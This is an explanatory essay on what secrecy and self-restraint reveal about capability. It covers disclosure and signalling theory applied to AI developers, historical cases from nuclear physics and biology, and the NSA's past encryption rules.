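Some claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Those models fit a company that can show its test results to someone competent to judge them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, founded this line of work. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

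CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the reasoning economists call unravelling. Suppose ten developers have models that score from 1 to 10 for capability. Each can prove its score for free, and each wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all ten stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 and above would publish. The remaining scores average 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 would publish too. The average would then fall to 2, so the developer with a 3 would publish, followed by the developer with a 2, leaving only the weakest with no reason to publish. On this argument, outsiders should assume a model is weak if its developer boasts of a dangerous capability, could easily prove it, and does not.

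Publishing proof can be dangerous, though, and the danger tends to grow with the capability. The simplest way to prove that a model can break a cipher is to publish the break. Suppose that the developers with scores of 8, 9 and 10 cannot publish their evidence without helping attackers, while the other seven can publish freely. The developers with 6 and 7 still publish. The remaining eight models, scored 1 to 5 and 8 to 10, average 5.25, so the developer with a 5 prefers to stay silent and let outsiders assume the average. Because both the weakest and the strongest developers are now silent, outsiders learn almost nothing from silence. Anthropic and OpenAI's refusal to publish their methods for attacking cryptography is not a sign that the methods are poor.

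A developer can partly solve this problem by showing its evidence in confidence to a government agency or an evaluator. The public then has to trust only that body's word. Outsiders can reasonably hold a developer's silence against it if it refused such a check when one was available.

A developer may also have no evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when outsiders do not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are two developers at each score from 1 to 10, and only one of each pair has run the tests that would prove its score. The tested developers with scores of 5 and above publish. The ten untested developers and the four tested ones with lower scores stay silent, and their average score is about 4.6. Silence therefore lowers outsiders' estimate by less than a point from the overall average of 5.5, whereas full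 unravelling would lower it to 1. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities is slow and imperfect, so a developer that publishes no evidence may not have any yet.

Another exception, mentioned in the blog's title, is that silence can be safest when a firm does not know what its audience wants. An AI developer often speaks to both investors who value capability and officials who fear it, so evidence that pleases investors may alarm officials.

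### When restraint earns praise

Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how AI developers can signal that their technology is good for society. The paper draws on evolutionary game theory, where a signal's meaning comes from how people use it over time and need not match what the sender intended. Rosenstock argues that stated commitments to behave ethically cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. Even if the employees who write a set of principles are sincere, the document may be useless for predicting what the company will do.

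Rosenstock prefers signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is fit, because an unfit gazelle could not leap that high. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can copy them. Using an earlier mathematical model, Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor found that cost and difficulty of faking could substitute for each other in sustaining cooperation. Likewise, one of the two outside tests in the developers' game deters the weak developer because it is expensive, and the other because it is hard to pass.

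Signals also become less informative over time. Rosenstock invokes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The game illustrates how quickly this could happen to restraint. With 20 strong developers in 100 and a D of 120, withholding had a likelihood ratio of 4 when a reputation was worth 20. If investors became more excited and a reputation was worth 40, another 40 weak developers would withhold. Only 20 of the 80 withheld models would then be strong, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.3. A forecaster who learned from early cases that withheld models were impressive would overestimate the later ones.

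Gradual exaggeration is harder to spot than outright lying. Rosenstock points out that a seller can shrink a "bushel" unnoticed more easily than a kilogram, because the vaguer word tolerates small changes in use. "Dangerous" is at least as vague, so companies could apply it more loosely with each release without any of them telling an obvious lie.

The paper offers a framework but no data on how companies behave. Rosenstock concedes that nobody can detect intentions directly, so two companies that make the same promise may look identical until they act. The result about cost and faking depends on the same parties dealing with each other repeatedly, and on some of them being willing to trust first. Companies may also be unable to send costly signals and still compete.

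### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops, and that money is gone whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon was puzzled that real governments do not always behave as the model predicts.

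The sales that a developer loses during a delay are a sunk cost and don't stop it from releasing the model next month. A developer could instead tie its hands by agreeing to pay 30 if auditors later found that a model it had called too dangerous was ordinary. If the auditors would catch a weak model half the time, copying the strong developer would cost the weak one 15 on average and leave it with 5, so it would release. The strong developer would never pay the penalty, so its threshold for withholding would stay at 80. Tying hands is cheaper for honest senders than sinking costs, which is one reason why leaders in Fearon's model prefer it.

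The timing of a commitment affects what it reveals about a developer's expectations. A developer that promises never to release a model able to design a bioweapon gives up nothing if it expects never to build one, so early promises of this kind are easiest for developers that expect the least capable models.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Fearon's distinction to a race between countries. They ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty, since rivals who feared this might attack first. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs cannot signal this peaceful intention.

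For example, suppose a war would do 50 units of damage to each side, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful government would give up as much as 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 150, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate its rival later. It will match any sacrifice that a peaceful government is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from the sacrifice. Like the weak developer, the aggressive government has more to gain from being believed.

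Tying a government's hands works better. If the United States would lose 100 or more by dominating its rival, even an aggressive government would choose not to. Both kinds of government would accept such a penalty to avoid a war, so the rival still could not tell which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to know, because neither would dominate it. A binding restriction can therefore make an actor's conduct predictable without revealing what the actor wants or believes.

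Patell and Guest admit two serious limits. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties that look enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country gained by it. The second, the type shift problem, is that a peaceful government may be replaced or change its mind. In their model, a rival holds off only if the probability of such a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If those losses are 50 and 500, the highest probability the rival will accept is 10 percent. This threshold has the same form as the break-even probability. The type shift problem applies to companies too, since new managers can lift their predecessors' restrictions.

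They also accept that AI might never give one country such a decisive advantage, and that their stronger proposals are speculative. In one, the United States would keep AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the United States broke its word. They think restraint becomes much easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure how capable and how hostile the United States will be.

Uncertain rivals may also learn things from US restrictions that the United States did not mean to disclose. Patell and Guest propose tighter congressional oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes when the weapons come from AI, but warn that this change could itself suggest that such weapons are on the way. Revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could similarly lead rivals to think that Washington knows something about new AI capabilities, and so speed up the competition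 that the revision was supposed to calm. Patell and Guest regard such measures as relatively weak evidence of a decisive advantage, since a new but less powerful weapon would also explain them.

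## Did scientists' secrecy and moratoria foreshadow what came?

Patell and Guest worry that secrecy can unintentionally reveal what it is meant to hide, as it did in 1942. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on uranium fission and correctly concluded that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. Historians can now examine several such episodes in physics and biology and compare what insiders expected when they held work back with what followed, judging capability and harm separately. Famous cases make restrictions look like better predictors of capability than they are, because people forget pauses over work that came to nothing.

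### Szilard's campaign against publication

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, worked out how scientists might release nuclear energy. If a particle such as a neutron could make a nucleus give off two more, each of those could act on another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

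In January 1939 news reached New York, where Szilard now lived, that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Szilard's campaign for secrecy was more a precaution against a chain reaction than a prediction of one.

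By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. On 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but within days he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's circle then tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to do the same. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons.

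Not everyone who agreed expected a bomb. Niels Bohr strongly doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, yet he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. Victor Weisskopf, who signed the group's telegram to the French, remembered the effort as a "hopeless thing" that they felt they had to try. Taking part also required little sacrifice, because authors would still send their papers to journals, which would certify who had made a discovery first, and the cooperating laboratories would still exchange manuscripts. Under the break-even formula, a restriction that requires little sacrifice implies only a weak belief, so even a unanimous pact would not have shown that physicists thought a bomb likely.

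The pact failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. The team believed that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and that industrial power from uranium was much closer. They doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement, and they feared losing research funding if others published first. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities.

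Hardly anyone on either side foresaw the timing. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought any weapon would be a matter for the next generation. Joliot's team was right about the bomb that physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. In spring 1940, however, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain worked out that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a little over six years after Szilard's group asked for silence.

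The capability therefore arrived sooner than most insiders expected, by routes that nobody was trying to hide in 1939. Szilard's group most feared a bomb in Hitler's hands, but he never got one, and the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were American.

### The graphite measurement

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he tried to hold back papers one at a time. In February he withheld his own calculations, which showed a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor would work, and in the spring he persuaded Turner to delay the paper on plutonium. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring their own field without a government order. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed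 the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". By then physicists had learned more about fission and Germany was overrunning France, so an outsider could not have told from the censorship alone how much each had contributed to it.

One of the results they withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient choice if it absorbed few enough. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it very small. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to.

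Weart thinks this decision might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists concluded from their own experiment that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never obtained enough of it.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of what Bothe thought was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. From the distance they calculated that the graphite's absorption, a measure of how readily its nuclei capture neutrons, was 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at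 most 7.8. The true figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe had missed the graphite's boron, much of which escapes as gas during burning, and he had used the same wrong value as the Americans for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons.

After correcting for that error, Park and colleagues put the absorption of the German graphite at 7.7 millibarns, 70 percent more than the roughly 4.5 of the American graphite Fermi tested in May 1942. Even with the American graphite, each generation of neutrons produced only 0.995 times as many in the next, and a self-sustaining reaction needs at least 1. American manufacturers then lowered the absorption enough by using unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942. Siemens, which made the German graphite, had lost its imports of American petroleum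 coke in January 1940, three months before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement.

Publishing the American figure would have told the Germans that impurities caused most of the absorption, but they found this out anyway. Wilhelm Hanle detected boron in the graphite in April 1941. In its review of February 1942, the German Army acknowledged the impurities but rejected graphite because purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce. A Siemens manager did claim in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large experiment, so a small quantity would have been of little use. The secrecy probably hindered Germany much less than Weart supposed.

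The Americans were unsure of the figure themselves. When they repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns instead of 3.0, and Park and colleagues think the original was close to the true value only because of errors in the experiment. In February 1941 Szilard wrote that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising than graphite. Keeping the figure secret showed that he thought it might help Germany, but he did not expect graphite to prove the best material.

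### What Flerov read in the silence

Foreign readers could notice the censorship. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered in 1940 with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. During the war he looked for new work on fission in foreign journals and found none. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) reports that he concluded from its absence in American, British and German journals that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to colleagues, officials and, in 1942, Stalin. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

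The gap was much stronger evidence of a weapons project in the United States than in the other two countries. Nations at war censor any research that might help an enemy, and Weart notes that French, German and British scientists had withheld work on anything remotely military since September 1939. The United States was still neutral when its physicists stopped publishing. Suppose a whole field would disappear from a neutral country's journals 80 percent of the time if the country had a weapons project and 5 percent of the time if it did not. The disappearance would then have a likelihood ratio of 16. For a country at war, the figures might be 95 and 70 percent, a ratio of about 1.4.

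Flerov happened to be right about Britain and was largely wrong about Germany. German physicists were studying uranium, but in early 1942 the Army handed their work to a civilian ministry because it judged that the work would not decide the war. Soviet scientists who later went to Germany, including Flerov, found that the project had not advanced very far. Even in the American case, the silence showed only that people were trying to build a bomb, since nobody had yet made a reactor work when Flerov wrote to Stalin.

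The museum finds it unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, and Shamberg judges that it did not play a decisive role, though popular accounts often credit it with starting the Soviet project. Soviet intelligence in London had already learned in September 1941 that a British committee thought it possible to develop a bomb in two years. Shamberg names the diplomat Donald Maclean as the source. David Holloway, the author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks it was almost certainly John Cairncross, another member of the same spy ring, according to a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

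Stolen documents did not persuade everyone either. Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation meant to waste Soviet resources. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trick, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Beria still signed a summary of the British material for Stalin in March 1942. The State Defence Committee ordered uranium mining in November 1942 and set up an atomic project in February 1943. The Wilson Center credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with this small start, although the scientists Stalin's officials consulted did not know what the spies had found.

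Leonid Kvasnikov, who directed scientific espionage for the secret police, also noticed the missing papers, reached the same conclusion as Flerov and told his officers abroad to find the laboratories. The bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, an associate of the project's scientific director Igor Kurchatov, as recalling that the lack of any American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The silence may have given the Soviets more reason to spy than to build a bomb.

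The Soviet bomb project remained small until the war ended. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Stalin made the bomb his top national priority only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led American officials to consider a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". In this weapon, a fission explosion would ignite a heavy form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask the Soviet Union to make the same pledge.

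The committee still gave the project "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Its members objected to the bomb because it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with no upper limit on its yield, and the majority feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought the country could do without it, since its fission bombs would allow a comparable reprisal if the Soviet Union ever used a Super.

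The commissioners who received this advice agreed about the physics but disagreed about what to do. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), all five accepted that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that it would take at least three years, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a comparable time. Three commissioners recommended against development. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead provided the military agreed. An outsider could have learned nothing from their votes alone about whether the bomb would work.

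The forecast by Oppenheimer's committee proved slightly cautious at most, though critics later suggested that the committee had deliberately understated the technical prospects. President Truman rejected its advice in January 1950. That August Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still found it "impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller conceived a different design, and on 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT. The device was far too bulky to use as a weapon, but bombs that aircraft could carry followed in 1954, still within the committee's five years. As in 1939, the people urging restraint had not foreseen the route that succeeded.

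The majority was less accurate about the Soviet Union, thinking it "by no means certain" that the country would have the weapon within a decade. Soviet scientists tested a 400-kiloton thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a 1.6-megaton bomb, closer to the American design, in November 1955.

Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war. The commissioners raised the possibility that radioactivity from perhaps ten such bombs would dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. The nuclear powers later tested far more than ten in the open air. Fallout spread around the world and made people near some of the tests ill, but it did not cause the global disaster the committee had worried about. The arms race the commissioners expected if both countries proceeded did happen.

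### Pauses in gene splicing and influenza research

Nuclear physicists withheld results that might lead to a weapon years later, whereas biologists have more often paused work they could already do. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group feared that such bacteria might infect people. It based its concern on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and expected the techniques to help solve important scientific and practical problems.

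In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause lifted. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that courts might hold them liable for accidents, which gave them a reason for caution unrelated to biology. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the work it funded. It began relaxing them within three years, after tests and expert reviews suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium was unlikely to spread.

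Anyone who took the 1974 letter as a sign that gene splicing would be powerful was right. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. But an outsider could have learned as much from published work, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the letter, had spliced genes and copied them in bacteria in 1973. The feared harm did not appear, and Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless such experiments without a reported incident. The early precautions may have helped, but no incidents were reported after the rules loosened either.

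The influenza pause of 2012 is even weaker evidence of what insiders expected. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked them to leave details out of their papers. In January 2012, amid public alarm, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They defended its value and said governments needed time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year, and both papers appeared in full during it. Outsiders already knew about the capability, and the researchers' reasons for stopping were largely political. No known outbreak has come from the altered viruses. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died.

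### Edited children and mirror bacteria

Early calls for restraint on editing human embryos did foreshadow the research that followed. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier and colleagues argued in *Nature* against making genetic changes that children would inherit, and said that studies on human embryos would probably be published soon. A week later another group, which included Berg and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, strongly discouraged any attempt to make such changes in patients. In April a team in Guangzhou published the first study of edited human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. The intended change appeared in only a small share of them. Outsiders were right to take the warnings seriously, although Lanphier's statement that studies were probably coming was more informative than the call for restraint.

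An international summit in December 2015 called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus. In November 2018, less than four years after the first calls for restraint, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Part of what critics feared had happened, since someone had made edited children before the method was ready and without any consensus. The changes did not match the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and the twins' cells may not all carry the same changes. Nobody has published enough about the twins' health to show whether the editing hurt them. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

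The warning about mirror bacteria came much further in advance. Living things build proteins from left-handed molecules and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They wrote that the ability to do so was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances.

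The people who gave this urgent warning did not think mirror life was imminent. The break-even formula explains why they spoke so early. They feared an enormous loss, and stopping a field that barely exists would sacrifice little. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards a mirror cell, which is good evidence that the fear was sincere but little evidence about the date. The forecast's timing can't be proved wrong until someone makes a mirror bacterium or the mid-2030s arrive.

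### The American renunciation of biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, committing the United States to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said publicly that the consequences of such weapons might be uncontrollable, which sounds like a high estimate of what they could do. Another reason was their low military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill and depend on the weather, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them for deterrence. Officials also worried that American work would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

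The Americans gave up germ weapons because they judged them to be of limited use. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had shown that clouds of germs could infect animals over wide areas. An outsider would therefore have been wrong to infer from the decision either that the weapons did not work or that the Americans valued them highly.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, so the memoir is better evidence of what its members came to believe than of the first reaction in Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that US disinformation passed through double agents encouraged the Soviet belief in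 a secret American programme.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. Suspicion was one cause, but leading Soviet biologists also wanted military money for molecular biology. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Flerov correctly inferred a secret American nuclear programme from the lack of fission papers in scientific journals. A generation later, Soviet officials wrongly inferred a secret American biological weapons programme from Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up such weapons, which they could not verify. If they would have suspected a secret programme whether or not Nixon renounced the weapons, they were treating his renunciation as no evidence either way, a likelihood ratio of one.

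The table scores each restriction as of December 2026.

| Restriction | What insiders expected | Did the capability arrive? | Did the feared harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A bomb was possible, but most thought it distant | Yes, in 1945 | No German bomb; American bombs destroyed two cities |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 (advice rejected) | Better than even within five years | Yes, tested in 1952 | Arms race and fallout, but no use in war |
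| Biological weapons, 1969 | Workable, but of little use to a nuclear power | It already existed | In part: the Soviet programme grew, and a leak killed at least 66 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Useful, with unknown risks | Yes, human insulin by 1978 | None reported |
| H5N1 transmissibility, 2012 | Already achieved | It already existed | None known |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Embryo studies imminent, clinical use unsafe | Yes, births announced in 2018 | In part: premature use, with unknown effects on health |
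| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | At least a decade away | Too early to score | Too early to score |

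## What did the NSA's rules on encryption reveal about its abilities?

The NSA rarely explains its decisions, so outsiders have spent half a century guessing at its abilities from its rules. Soviet officials had no way to check whether the United States had really given up germ weapons, but leaks, insiders' disclosures and later research have settled several of the guesses about the NSA.

The NSA both makes and breaks codes, and these jobs can conflict. The agency may weaken a cipher to help its codebreakers, or strengthen one because it has privately found an attack. Outsiders who notice an unexplained rule often can't tell which has happened, so they may correctly conclude that the agency knows something but mistake a strengthened cipher for a weakened one, or the reverse.

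### Why key length matters

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share. A key of k bits can take 2ᵏ values, and an eavesdropper can try them one by one until the message becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

Key length therefore sets an upper limit on a cipher's strength that anyone can calculate. The cipher will be weaker if someone finds a mathematical shortcut. RSA and elliptic curves need longer keys than ordinary ciphers because researchers have found such shortcuts. The best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which makes the curve roughly as strong as a good cipher with a 128-bit key. RSA needs a 3,072-bit key for the same strength.

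### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had advised IBM on the design. Critics distrusted DES because its key had only 56 bits and because nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the S-boxes, eight tables that do most of the scrambling.

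Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, argued in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every DES key in about 20 hours. They thought it would cost about $20 million, which the NSA could afford and most others could not. Many critics concluded that the agency had wanted a key short enough for it to search.

Later evidence supports much of this. A declassified NSA history records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman's machine would have searched every 48-bit key in under five minutes. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA could have built one years earlier, but it has never said whether it did.

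Critics also suspected that the S-boxes hid a "trap door", a weakness known only to the designers. Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had chosen the S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis, a technique then unknown to outsiders.

In this attack, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Both messages in a pair are mixed with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then follow the difference between the two messages through the cipher without knowing the key. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. In each round, an S-box can turn one input difference into several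 output differences, some more likely than others. If a chain of differences across the rounds is likely enough, the attacker can detect it in the encrypted output and work back to the key.

IBM's designers made every such chain unlikely. Each S-box takes in six bits, so 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference. The designers allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference, so a given input difference leads to any particular output difference with a chance of at most 1 in 4. They also arranged the cipher so that a chain would pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes a round on average, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance that a chain holds is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion.

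The technique became public in 1990, when Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. They later extended it to the full 16 rounds, but the attacker would need the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

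IBM's team had known of the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". According to Coppersmith, IBM kept its design criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a tool that worked against many ciphers and would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. The secrecy protected "the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses". Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, said he locked up its papers because the NSA told him to, according to the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

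It is unclear how much the NSA contributed to the tables. Schneier credits the agency's "tweaks" with improving them, whereas Coppersmith attributes the design to IBM's own knowledge of the attack. Either way, the NSA understood the attack about 16 years before the public did. Critics had correctly suspected that the tables hid something, but it was a defence that helped users rather than a trap door that helped the agency. The agency would have kept quiet about either, so its silence could not show which one the tables contained.

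The NSA's lead also had limits. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another technique, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about 9 trillion messages to break DES. The tables are much weaker against it than against the differential attack, which suggests that nobody involved in the 1970s had foreseen it.

The NSA made another unexplained change in 1995, when it slightly altered SHA, a hash function it had designed and proposed two years earlier. A hash function reduces any file to a short fingerprint. About a decade later, outside researchers found a fast way to make two files with the same fingerprint under the original version, but the altered version resisted their attack. As with DES, the change protected users, and the NSA probably made it because it had already found the weakness.

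### The 40-bit export limit

In 1992 the NSA agreed with American software companies on a quick route to an export license for products that used two particular ciphers, if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

People read the 40-bit limit on exported encryption as a sign of what the NSA could break, reasoning that an agency that spies on foreigners would not approve encryption it could not read. The case of Lotus Notes, an office program, supports this. In 1996 its makers won permission to export it with 64-bit keys by giving the NSA a way to learn 24 bits of each key. The NSA then had to search only the other 40 bits, the most the existing limit allowed, while everyone else had to search all 64.

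Members of the public soon showed how weak 40-bit encryption was. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in around 12 seconds.

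The inference that the NSA could break 40-bit keys was therefore correct, but it revealed little, since a student could break them too. The limit implied a minimum for the NSA's abilities but no maximum. An agency that could break 56-bit keys only slowly might still have insisted on 40 bits so that it could read many messages a day.

Changes to the limit were harder to interpret. The government began to allow 56-bit exports in late 1996, for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys, and in January 2000 it dropped the limit for most commercial products. This did not necessarily mean that the NSA had learned to break 128-bit ciphers, because the government had other reasons to give way. American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and courts had begun to treat source code as protected speech. The agency also had other ways to read messages. Documents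 that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 showed that it was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included getting companies to weaken their own products.

### The announcement of August 2015

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not too distant future". It advised partners that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to avoid spending much on them and to prepare for the new algorithms instead. The advice surprised cryptographers because the agency had promoted elliptic curves for two decades.

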